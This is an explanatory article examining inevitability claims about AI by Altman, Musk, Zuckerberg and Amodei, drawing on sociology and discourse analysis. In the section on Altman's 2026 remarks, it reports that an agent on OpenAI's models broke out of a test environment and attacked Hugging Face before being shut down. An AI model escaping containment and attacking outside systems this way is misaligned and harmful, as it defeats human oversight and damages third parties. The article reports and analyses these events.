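# Inevitability claims by AI executives and technology investors

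## What does it mean to claim that AI is inevitable?

An inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that some AI development, or its effect, will happen whatever people, firms or governments choose. The heads of AI companies make such claims, as do investors in these companies and the suppliers of their chips and computing power. The claims cover machines as capable as people, AI tools in every office, the disappearance of whole kinds of job, and the merger of humans with machines. A listener who accepts any of these claims has no reason to ask whether the predicted change should happen, only how to prepare for it.

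The idea is older than the AI industry. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. A few years later he predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams among the forerunners of the Singularitarians, a movement of the 1980s and 1990s whose members expected accelerating technology to reach a point, the Singularity, past which human affairs could not go on as before. The movement has since gone out of fashion, but Fisher and Severini still find its assumptions in current arguments about AI, including those of people who would reject the label.

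### Terms and speakers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Fisher and Severini mean AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and say they have nothing overly precise in mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet Fisher and Severini's definition years before it met OpenAI's, so the claim that AGI is certain is not very informative unless the speaker defines the term.

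Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. People who expect it to follow AGI usually base this on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn. Someone can think AGI is certain but doubt that this process will go very far.

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presents AI as the next great leap in human prosperity. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expects AI to bring enormous benefits, including the defeat of most diseases, but also warns of grave dangers. Elon Musk, who has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, helped found OpenAI, left, and started xAI as a rival. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder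 of Meta, wants to give each user a personal superintelligence. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, and urges companies and countries to build AI capacity of their own. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks AI will do the world good and dismisses the pessimists as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists".

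### Four things a speaker can call certain

People who call AI inevitable may be certain that it will arrive, that it will arrive at a particular time, that it will take a particular form, or that nobody could stop it. A speaker can believe any one of these claims and reject another.

- On arrival: "AGI is coming, because we have all decided to build it, and we could still decide not to." The speaker is sure that AGI will arrive and denies that it is unstoppable.
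- On the date: "If anyone ever builds AGI it will be before 2035, because after that the money runs out." Here the date is firm and the arrival is in doubt.
- On form: "It will be a language model in a data centre, and don't ask me in which decade."
- On stopping it: "Nobody could keep the labs from trying, and they may fail all the same."

AGI could be certain to arrive even if people are able to stop it, just as a man who will certainly eat breakfast tomorrow is still able to skip it. The claim that AGI will arrive means that it comes about under the course of action people will in fact take. The claim that nobody could stop it is much stronger, because it means that AGI comes about under every course of action open to people. Spending plans and rising test scores are evidence about the course people will take, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if governments or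 companies did something else.

Much also depends on whose actions *A* includes. "No single company could stop this" may well be true, since its competitors would carry on. "Nobody could stop this" is a stronger claim, because it has to hold even if the main companies and governments acted together. Speakers move from the first claim to the second without saying so, and the argument from rivalry with China depends heavily on whether that step is sound.

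The older writers divide along the same lines. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, declared in 1983 that the Singularity was inevitable but did not say what form it would take. He wrote that the technical process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who went to work at Google, is much more specific. He puts the Singularity in the mid-2040s, describes it as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence, and calls it "destiny". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2009, was more careful. He thought superhuman intelligence was likely if present trends in technology continued and superintelligence turned out to be feasible, but he held that nobody could guarantee either in advance.

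Fisher and Severini call Vinge and Kurzweil "strong" transformationalists because they consider transformation by AI inevitable, and Bostrom a "weak" one because he considers it probable. The strong position requires much more argument. Its holders must settle whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead technology forecasts are useful, and whether technology will stay on its present course. Fisher and Severini doubt that technical expertise alone justifies certainty, because detailed knowledge of today's models does not answer these questions. Their study classifies arguments but does not count how many people hold each one or show that the strong position is wrong.

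### Five questions to put to a statement

Five questions are enough to take most inevitability claims apart.

1. What does the speaker call certain: arrival, date, form, or that nobody could stop it?
2. On what grounds?
3. Whom does the speaker name as acting?
4. What does the speaker want the listener to do?
5. What does the speaker gain if the listener agrees?

Claims that AI is inevitable usually rest on a trend, competition, market forces or human nature, and these grounds are not equally good. Kurzweil has the most elaborate argument from a trend. He grants that progress in any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing fast and then leveling off. But he says that as one technology flattens, another takes over with a steeper curve, so overall growth remains steadily exponential. This answers the objection that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on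 a chip, must end some day, though it also depends on people finding, funding and building the next technology every time. A long run of successes is a reason to expect another, but it doesn't show that the next would come if people stopped paying for it.

In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge added competition as a reason to think AI is inevitable. He argued that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do whatever it took to build them first. This argument depends on what people want and what they expect of their rivals, and both can change. A company that would race a rival might hold back if it could verify that the rival was holding back too. Fisher and Severini note that the belief that AGI is approaching itself creates pressure to get there first, so the claim of inevitability helps produce the competition offered as evidence for it.

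Speakers who appeal to market forces say that investors will find a way to fund whatever is profitable. That is a decent prediction as long as the law allows the profit, so it cannot show that law would be useless. Human nature is the vaguest argument for inevitability. People are curious and ambitious, but they were just as curious and ambitious about technologies that they later banned, restricted or abandoned, so these traits cannot explain why some technologies went ahead and others did not.

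The grammar of a claim about AI can show or hide who is acting. "AI is coming for your job" mentions no one who is making this happen. Rephrased as "We are selling your employer a system to do your job", the claim identifies a seller and a buyer, and a listener could argue with either. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared essays by Altman and Amodei and found that each placed its writer's firm at the centre of the future without naming it as a commercial actor.

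Speakers use inevitability claims to ask investors for money, managers to adopt a product, lawmakers to drop or pre-empt a rule, and the public to put up with what follows. Each request needs a different kind of certainty. An investor who hears that AGI will arrive at some unknown date has no reason to buy this year, so a pitch for money needs a date, preferably a near one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how hype shortens the time people think they have and presses them to act before the opportunity vanishes. A lawmaker asked to give up on regulation has to believe instead that the regulation could not make a difference. If a speaker offers one kind of certainty but makes a request that needs another, the argument is missing a step.

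People who claim that AI is inevitable often have something obvious to gain. Barkett writes that a sceptical business reader might think the executives' essays use talk of inevitability to keep up a company's valuation and talk of benefits to humanity to keep regulators calm. He accepts this explanation but thinks it is incomplete, because the essays also help make the chief executive a recognised kind of authority, entitled to speak for humanity about its technological future.

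A financial interest in a claim does not make it false. A drug company profits when doctors believe its drug works, but the drug may still work. The belief may also come before the interest, since someone who sincerely expects AGI has good reason to found an AI company or buy shares in one. People on all sides of the debate have financial interests. Andreessen's "opportunists" are chief executives who, he says, would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors, and Andreessen himself is a prominent investor in AI.

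A speaker's interest in a claim makes their bare assertion weaker evidence for it. Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought it 50% likely that AGI is near should move only to about 53% on hearing the announcement. The listener should still judge the data and arguments behind the announcement on their merits. A statement made against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. But such a statement is good evidence that the speaker means it and much weaker evidence that the speaker is right. Hinton himself has attributed the difference between technology's optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

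### Forecasts that help to cause what they predict

A forecast about people, unlike a weather forecast, may change what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) recounts. Depositors come to believe that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it does not keep all its deposits in cash. Under Merton's definition, the belief must be false at the start and become true because of the behaviour it evokes. Forecasts about AI fit a looser version, in which a forecast need not start out false and only has to raise the chance of what it predicts, for instance by drawing in money and talent.

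A branch of sociology studies this effect in science and technology. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observed that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep funding it although nobody has yet shown that it is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is one of the field's standard statements. Barkett summarizes it as a study of how promising a technology brings in the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Konrad and Böhle (2019), in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes*, list nanotechnology, graphene and synthetic biology among the fields where promises got researchers, firms and policymakers to act. They add that shared expectations shape in advance which developments people regard as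 "possible or inevitable".

Belief cannot bring about every outcome. It can cause the whole of a bank run, because a run consists entirely of what depositors do. But whether a machine can outthink people in every field depends partly on facts that confidence cannot change, even if it attracts the money for data centres. The same researchers recognise this limit. *About the network*, a statement by the Expectations Network, a scholarly group founded in 2002, describes expectations as decisive for a technology's fortunes but adds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the outcome. Some inevitability claims are therefore much more open to self-fulfilment than others. "Every firm will adopt AI" is about what firms do, and firms will adopt AI if they believe it, whereas "Superintelligence will arrive" is only partly about what people do.

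A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it, as may happen when a prediction of disaster moves governments to prevent it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement signed by many leading AI scientists, warning of the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded with proposals for the global governance of AI.

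The other concept that bears on these claims is the sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared and publicly performed picture of a desirable future that people expect technology to bring. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced it by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run away and needed "containment". In South Korea, the dominant picture was "atoms for development", with reactors helping to build the nation. The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. This counts against the idea that a technology dictates its own future, since the physics was the same in both places. But two countries are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides how they pictured nuclear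 power.

*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, a guide to the concept from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, explains that imagined futures help governments justify new spending on science, and that scientific advances then strengthen the state's standing as a steward of the public good. In its collection of examples, the program finds a remarkably consistent fear of falling behind other nations in the speeches and reports of Western governments. The race argument about AI draws on the same fear. The collection also includes John F. Kennedy's moon speeches of 1961 and 1962. Kennedy had a rival to beat and a deadline, and he asked for a great deal of money, but he told his audience that they *chose* to go to the moon. A speaker can promote an imagined future without claiming that it is inevitable, and adding that claim tells the audience that they no longer have a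 choice.

Jasanoff and Kim first tied the concept to nations. Their 2015 collection, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, broadened it to include companies and defined it as visions that are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed" (quoted in the British Society for Literature and Science's 2017 review). Barkett applies the concept to OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks people ought to worry that a company promoting a picture of the future does not answer to voters, as a state does at least formally. His evidence is a close reading of two essays, so it bears on how executives present the future, not on whether lawmakers, investors or the public have believed them.

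## What have Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg said?

Altman and Zuckerberg each published an essay in the summer of 2025 saying that superintelligence was close. A year later Musk made a different claim, that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to.

### Sam Altman

Altman began *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his personal blog, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Taken literally, this means that there is no way back, because nothing can return from behind a black hole's event horizon. AI researchers use "takeoff" for a period in which AI improves very fast, usually because AI is helping to build its own successors.

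The essay's other claims are weaker. Altman writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence and that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights that led to OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3. But people can still abandon a project after finishing the hardest part. Altman never uses the word "inevitable", though TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* said he had revealed that AGI was "now inevitable".

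Altman is more careful about dates than about the pace of progress. He said 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could work out new insights and 2027 "may" bring robots able to do tasks in the real world, but that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating".

Altman bases his claim on feedback loops. Better AI speeds up research, including research on AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". AI also creates economic value, which pays for more data centres to run more powerful AI. Later, robots would build more robots and chip factories, and the cost of intelligence would fall close to the cost of electricity. His evidence for the research loop is scientists' reports that they are two or three times as productive as before. The robot loop was still hypothetical, and he introduces it with an "if".

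A loop of this kind doesn't necessarily lead to runaway growth. If a 10% improvement in AI enables researchers to make a further 5% improvement, which enables another 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 20%. Growth continues only if each improvement leads to another that is at least as large, and Altman doesn't estimate whether it does. The money loop, like Kurzweil's succession of technologies, also depends on people continuing to pay.

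Altman presents the arrival of superintelligence as much more certain than its outcome. He says the best path "might be something like" solving the alignment problem first, by which he means guaranteeing robustly that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Companies should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any one person, company or country hold too much of it. Society would have to decide the "broad bounds" within which people use it. He doesn't explain what should happen if companies can build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, which is the case in which the transition could go badly.

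In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman writes that "we (the whole industry, not just OpenAI) are building a brain for the world". Since the project has builders, a government could tell them to stop. He addressed the essay, like "The Intelligence Age" the year before, to the general public, and asked readers only to expect a manageable change and to start talking about the bounds on AI's use. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in fasterplease, a newsletter that favours faster growth, took the essay seriously but called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer".

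OpenAI's finances at the time support this. Evans (2025), in the technology analyst's newsletter *3 August 2025*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $12 billion and its weekly users at 700 million, and noted that it had raised money at a $300 billion valuation. Paying 25 times annual revenue makes sense only to investors who expect very rapid growth. By the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, OpenAI had also announced a huge data-centre construction programme with partners including Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. So the "flywheel" of construction that Altman cited as a reason to expect acceleration was partly his own company's spending plan, which depended on outside money.

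#### What Altman said in 2026

In April 2026, Altman described a future of widespread flourishing in *Our principles* (2026) and added that "this outcome is not guaranteed". In July he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, the public had learned that an agent running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, rejected Altman's claim in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Jackson said a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas the models in the attack were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

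A more serious problem with Altman's version is that it is hard to say what he would have to observe to conclude that the singularity had *not* started. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, so he could turn out to be wrong. Altman expects the change to begin while people are still in control and daily life still looks normal, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that anyone could then take each new capability as another sign that it has begun. Altman has also been relaxed about the definition of AGI. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), a September interview, he accepted a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter, then said that getting too hung up on it could make people lose sight of the magnitude of what was happening.

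In the same interview Altman said that OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or decline to release its strongest systems until it could make a convincing case that they were safe, and he called the Hugging Face attack the company's biggest wake-up call. In August he had told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In October he described to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, which suggests he does not think the form of the future is fixed. One of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, ends with a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

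Altman went further on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that the AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. That commitment makes sense only if it is possible never to build superintelligence, so either Altman did not mean his 2025 remark about the event horizon literally, or he has since changed his mind. A change of mind is plausible given his experiences that summer, and he conceded on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

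Altman has kept some of his earlier certainty. He and Brockman still think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In an X post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed in full, he wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable letting AI become. This presupposes that AI will become smarter than people and leaves society to decide by how much.

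Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman's proposal also did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs complied or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They did suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. They said they wanted shared rules because OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". Rules that bound every lab would remove that disadvantage, but they would constrain the leading lab first, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI would benefit commercially.

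At about the same time, Altman predicted at an Amazon Web Services conference that AI's acceleration would continue through 2027. By the end of that year, he said, what people expect AI to do will have "totally changed". Amazon Web Services sells computing power and access to OpenAI's models, and a dated forecast gives customers the kind of certainty a seller needs. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), the two companies used the event to expand their partnership, with up to $25 million in credits for customers who use OpenAI's security models. The forecast and the proposed limits can both be sincere, but a limit that took effect before the end of 2027 could make the forecast false, and OpenAI's own decisions will help determine which of them holds. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and in July MyJoyOnline had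 reported the suspicion that this gave it an interest in talking up the power of its tools, even when the news about them was alarming.

### Elon Musk

Musk has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2017 he wrote on Twitter that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In July 2023 he launched xAI. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the pause he had asked for would still have been running.

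Musk did not strictly contradict himself by signing the letter and founding the company, because the letter concerned systems beyond GPT-4 and the new company had none. Fortune (2023) reported that he said in June 2023 that he had not thought anyone would actually agree to the pause. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called it "sort of a collective action problem", meaning that each lab might be glad to see all of them slow down while none wanted to slow down alone. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called a pause "not plausibly implementable". Pichai's diagnosis explains why a voluntary pause was likely to fail, but it doesn't show that a binding one would fail too, because rules that apply to everybody are the standard remedy for such problems.

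Musk gave a safety reason for xAI in July 2023, arguing in a Twitter conversation that a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity, according to Shin (2023) in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. xAI named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as its adviser, which Fortune (2023) took as a sign of Musk's old concerns. Musk was offering to build the technology better than his rivals would, and that reason for taking part doesn't depend on the technology being inevitable.

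Musk's later remarks sound more resigned. In October 2024, at an investment summit in Riyadh, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because even then he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

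Musk made the full claim in July 2026, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. He said progress in AI and robotics had been so rapid that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) ran under the headline "AI is inevitable", in quotation marks, and reported that Musk saw no point in trying to stop or slow superintelligence because "it can't be done". Those are the outlet's words. In the sentence that others quoted directly, Musk speaks only of what he could do by himself, and that weaker claim is almost certainly true.

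Musk supports his claim with a short history of AI labs, described in CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*, a Romanian report on the interview. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and both now compete with the other labs. He concluded that every path seems to lead to faster AI, and that a person can either be sad about that or join in. This history is decent evidence that founding another lab does not slow AI down, however worried the founder is, and xAI is another example. It is not evidence about whether laws or treaties could slow AI down, because none of the steps in his history involved one.

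Musk then said that even if there were an off button, we probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. He also stood by his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that robots destroy humanity. His argument therefore rests on the judgement that a very good future is worth that risk, whether or not AI can be stopped. People might disagree strongly with that judgement, and "it's coming anyway" gives them the impression that their disagreement doesn't matter.

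Musk's proposals in the interview are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Fortune reported that he wanted the leading labs to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, with the government stepping in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that another had flagged. Soha's *Elon Musk công khai ý tưởng về tương lai công nghệ AI*, a Vietnamese account, adds that rivals would get one or two weeks to look for flaws in each other's models before release, and that Musk thought this would work only if leading Chinese labs joined as well as American ones. He was even ready to set aside his lawsuits against Altman. A two-week delay is far less than stopping AI, but if fierce competitors in two rival countries can agree to one, it is hard to maintain that they could never agree to a longer one.

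Musk's financial interest had grown enormously by then. SpaceX, his rocket company, had listed its shares in June 2026, and according to Soha the listing at one point took his fortune to $1.25 trillion. His AI company is now called SpaceXAI, Tesla makes humanoid robots, and he wants to put AI data centres in space, presumably on SpaceX's rockets. The belief that AI and robots will soon do most work supports the value of all these ventures. In the same interview he said he had taken SpaceX public partly so that the public "could own a piece" of it. In March 2023, by contrast, a pause would have served his interests, because he had no frontier model of his own and it would have held back OpenAI, the company he had left. Still, his warnings go back at least to 2017, so the pause letter was more than a tactic against a competitor.

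In November 2026 Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived. He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that an Anthropic researcher had announced proving with the company's Claude model. He presented no specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). In July he had expected AI to pass the sum of human intelligence in about five years, which is a higher bar, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and long-standing sceptic of such claims, replied to Musk that there were still no cars able to drive themselves in all conditions. His objection is fair if superintelligence has to beat people in nearly every field, but weaker if excelling at mathematics is enough.

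### Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg released his memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025, hours before Meta reported its quarterly results. "Developing superintelligence is now in sight," he wrote. As evidence he cited "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no measurements and did not say which systems he meant, so outsiders could not check the claim or judge whether the improvement was likely to speed up.

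Zuckerberg said it was "an open question" what people would use superintelligence for. He predicted that the rest of the decade would determine whether it became a tool for "personal empowerment" or a force focused on replacing large parts of society. In the first future, everyone would have an AI that knows them well and helps them reach their goals. He attributed the second to unnamed others in the industry, who he said wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity on a "dole". He did not discuss a future in which companies decline to build superintelligence. The choice he offered readers was between companies' visions for the technology, and Meta was the only company he named.

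Zuckerberg makes some of his predictions about use without conditions. He writes that devices such as glasses that see and hear what their wearer does "will become our primary computing devices". Meta sells such glasses. Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* (2025) described the memo as a ploy to help Meta catch up with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Zuckerberg also promised to put power in people's hands, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", that is, about which models it lets anyone download and run. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a hint that the company might scale back its open releases. Meta would then set the terms on which people use their personal superintelligence.

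The memo did not have to persuade many people inside the company. Evans pointed out that Meta is the only large consumer technology company still run by its founder, and that Zuckerberg has both the authority and the special shares to act on his own judgement. This matters for a claim of inevitability because, if Meta does build superintelligence, Zuckerberg's choice to fund it will be a large part of the reason.

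On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but said that building too slowly was the greater risk because superintelligence could come sooner than a cautious company had planned for. This argument works even if superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, provided that being late would be expensive enough. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence is slow to arrive, and that the chance of an early arrival is 10%. Building early is then the better bet only if being late would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion, because a tenth of that sum equals nine-tenths of $200 billion. At even odds, a loss of a little over $200 billion would be enough. For comparison, NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market* (2026) put Meta's entire market value at nearly $1.8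 trillion in October 2026.

The argument depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon, and a confident memo about it being "in sight" makes that seem more likely. It also depends on what competitors do, because a company is late only relative to others, and Meta would lose less by slowing down if the other labs did the same.

Meta planned capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, mostly on data centres and equipment, nearly double what it spent in 2025. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026, pointing to more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada who had used Muse, the company's AI agent, in its first six weeks. Revenue rose 26%, but profit was almost 50% below what investors had expected. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* attributed the shortfall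 to a $9.9 billion legal charge. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, listed both AI spending and legal settlements among the pressures on profit and on free cash flow, the money left over after investment.

On the same day, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it can use to raise money, pay staff and buy companies without diluting Zuckerberg's control. Shareholders who buy them will help fund his bet on superintelligence but will have no say in whether it continues. Zuckerberg therefore needs investors to keep believing that superintelligence is near and valuable, much as he needed them to believe in the metaverse, his earlier bet on virtual worlds.

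### The statements side by side

| Speaker and statement | What he calls certain | Grounds | Request | Interest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 essay | Superintelligence is close and progress will keep accelerating; alignment and wide access remain open | Past scientific insights; feedback loops in research, investment and robotics | Expect a manageable change; start discussing the bounds | OpenAI valued at $300 billion on $12 billion of annualised revenue, with a vast data-centre programme to fund |
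| Altman, November 2026 post | AI will go on getting smarter; how far it exceeds people is for society to decide | Risk of losing control; models are getting harder to monitor | Shared limits for all frontier labs | A planned stock-market listing; a safety pause that rivals did not have to match |
| Musk, July 2026 interview | He could not stop AI if he wanted to | Pace of progress; every new lab has added to the competition | Labs review each other's models, with government as a last resort | Newly listed SpaceX, which includes his AI company; Tesla's robots |
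| Zuckerberg, July 2025 memo | Superintelligence is in sight; its use is an open question | "Glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves | Back Meta's "personal" version | Heavy AI spending to justify to investors; smart glasses to sell |

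## Which metaphors and historical comparisons make AI look unstoppable?

TechRadar's writer read "inevitable" into an essay in which Altman never used the word. A speaker can convey a claim without arguing for it or stating it. One way is what linguists call presupposition, in which the speaker takes something for granted and a listener who denies the sentence still accepts it. If one person says the road to Lisbon is short and another says it's long, both accept that there is a road to Lisbon. In September 2024 Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". A critic who replies that chips and power stations won't be enough still accepts that there is an Intelligence Age and a path leading to it.

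Most listeners can't check metaphors and historical parallels against the technology. Fisher and Severini argue that even experts' disagreements about AI's long-run future have more to do with heuristics, metaphors and "folk theories" than with technical knowledge.

### Four moves in two essays

Barkett compared "The Intelligence Age" with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was published a few weeks later and is about ten times as long. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI could do for health, mental illness, poverty, democracy and work "if everything goes right". Barkett used critical discourse analysis, examining what the two writers included and left out, how they framed it, and what position each wrote from. He reasoned that rival companies have an incentive to sound different, so anything their leaders' essays share probably reflects the position the companies are in.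 He found four moves that both essays make.

Barkett uses the term self-exemption for a writer disowning the role of prophet and then taking it up. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett answers the objection that this is ordinary hedging by arguing that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it, which Amodei's preface does not do.

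That is fair to the preface but not to the rest of the essay. Amodei thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time. He is also much less confident about politics than about medicine, and sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace. The evidence that Altman does the same is thin. Barkett says that both essays open this way, but the line he cites from Altman, that this "will not be an entirely positive story", comes about two-thirds of the way through and is an admission of risk, unrelated to prophecy.

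Teleological naturalization means presenting AI as the next step in a story already under way. Amodei writes that simple moral intuitions lead eventually to democracy and the rule of law, that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI can get us there faster. Barkett thinks this makes opposition to AI look like a moral error. He also objects to Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", which describes a world where democracies keep the upper hand, because he thinks it presents something fragile as permanent. But Amodei says a coalition of democracies could "optimistically" reach that outcome, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

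Barkett overlooks a much plainer claim of inevitability. In explaining why he usually talks about risks, Amodei says the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" and that powerful market forces drive it. He states the claim openly and gives a reason for it, so readers can argue with him. The exception in brackets is large, since it allows that AI development might stop. Amodei then sets aside the question of "when (or if)" powerful AI will arrive and assumes that it will come reasonably soon. This is a legitimate way to write about consequences, but after reading thousands of words based on the assumption, a reader may remember it as a forecast.

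Barkett uses "qualified acknowledgment" to mean admitting a problem and immediately making it part of an optimistic picture. Altman expects significant change in the labour market, then says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. The comparison invites the reader to judge a lost job from a hundred years later, rather than from the position of a lamplighter who lost his at fifty.

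Finally, Barkett describes implicit indispensability, in which the writer portrays his company as necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. The simplest device is the word "we". When Altman writes that "we need to drive down the cost of compute", he could mean humanity, the industry or OpenAI, which buys a great deal of compute. Amodei ends with "the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", but Barkett thinks the ambition of the preceding pages cancels out this modesty.

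Barkett's case is weaker for Amodei than for Altman. He counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, but there are at least four, including one in the acknowledgements. Amodei also says at the start that he runs the company and that AI firms praising AI "can come off like propagandists", so readers know he has an interest. Altman's essay does not mention OpenAI.

### "Deep learning worked"

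Altman asks how humanity reached "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity" and answers in three words: "deep learning worked." Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, underlies all the current frontier models. Barkett writes that the phrase reduces a history of disputed technical decisions, competing research programmes and enormous spending to a brute fact, as if deep learning worked "the way gravity works". He calls the phrase a passive construction. It is grammatically active, but he is right that it mentions no person.

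Altman's next line, which Barkett doesn't discuss, mentions the role people played. Altman adds that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". The full answer therefore makes three claims, which depend on human choice to different degrees. Whether neural networks can learn is a fact about the world that nobody chose. Researchers have found that the networks improve with scale over the sizes they have tried, and this may or may not continue. The spending is a decision that investors and companies have to make again each year with larger sums.

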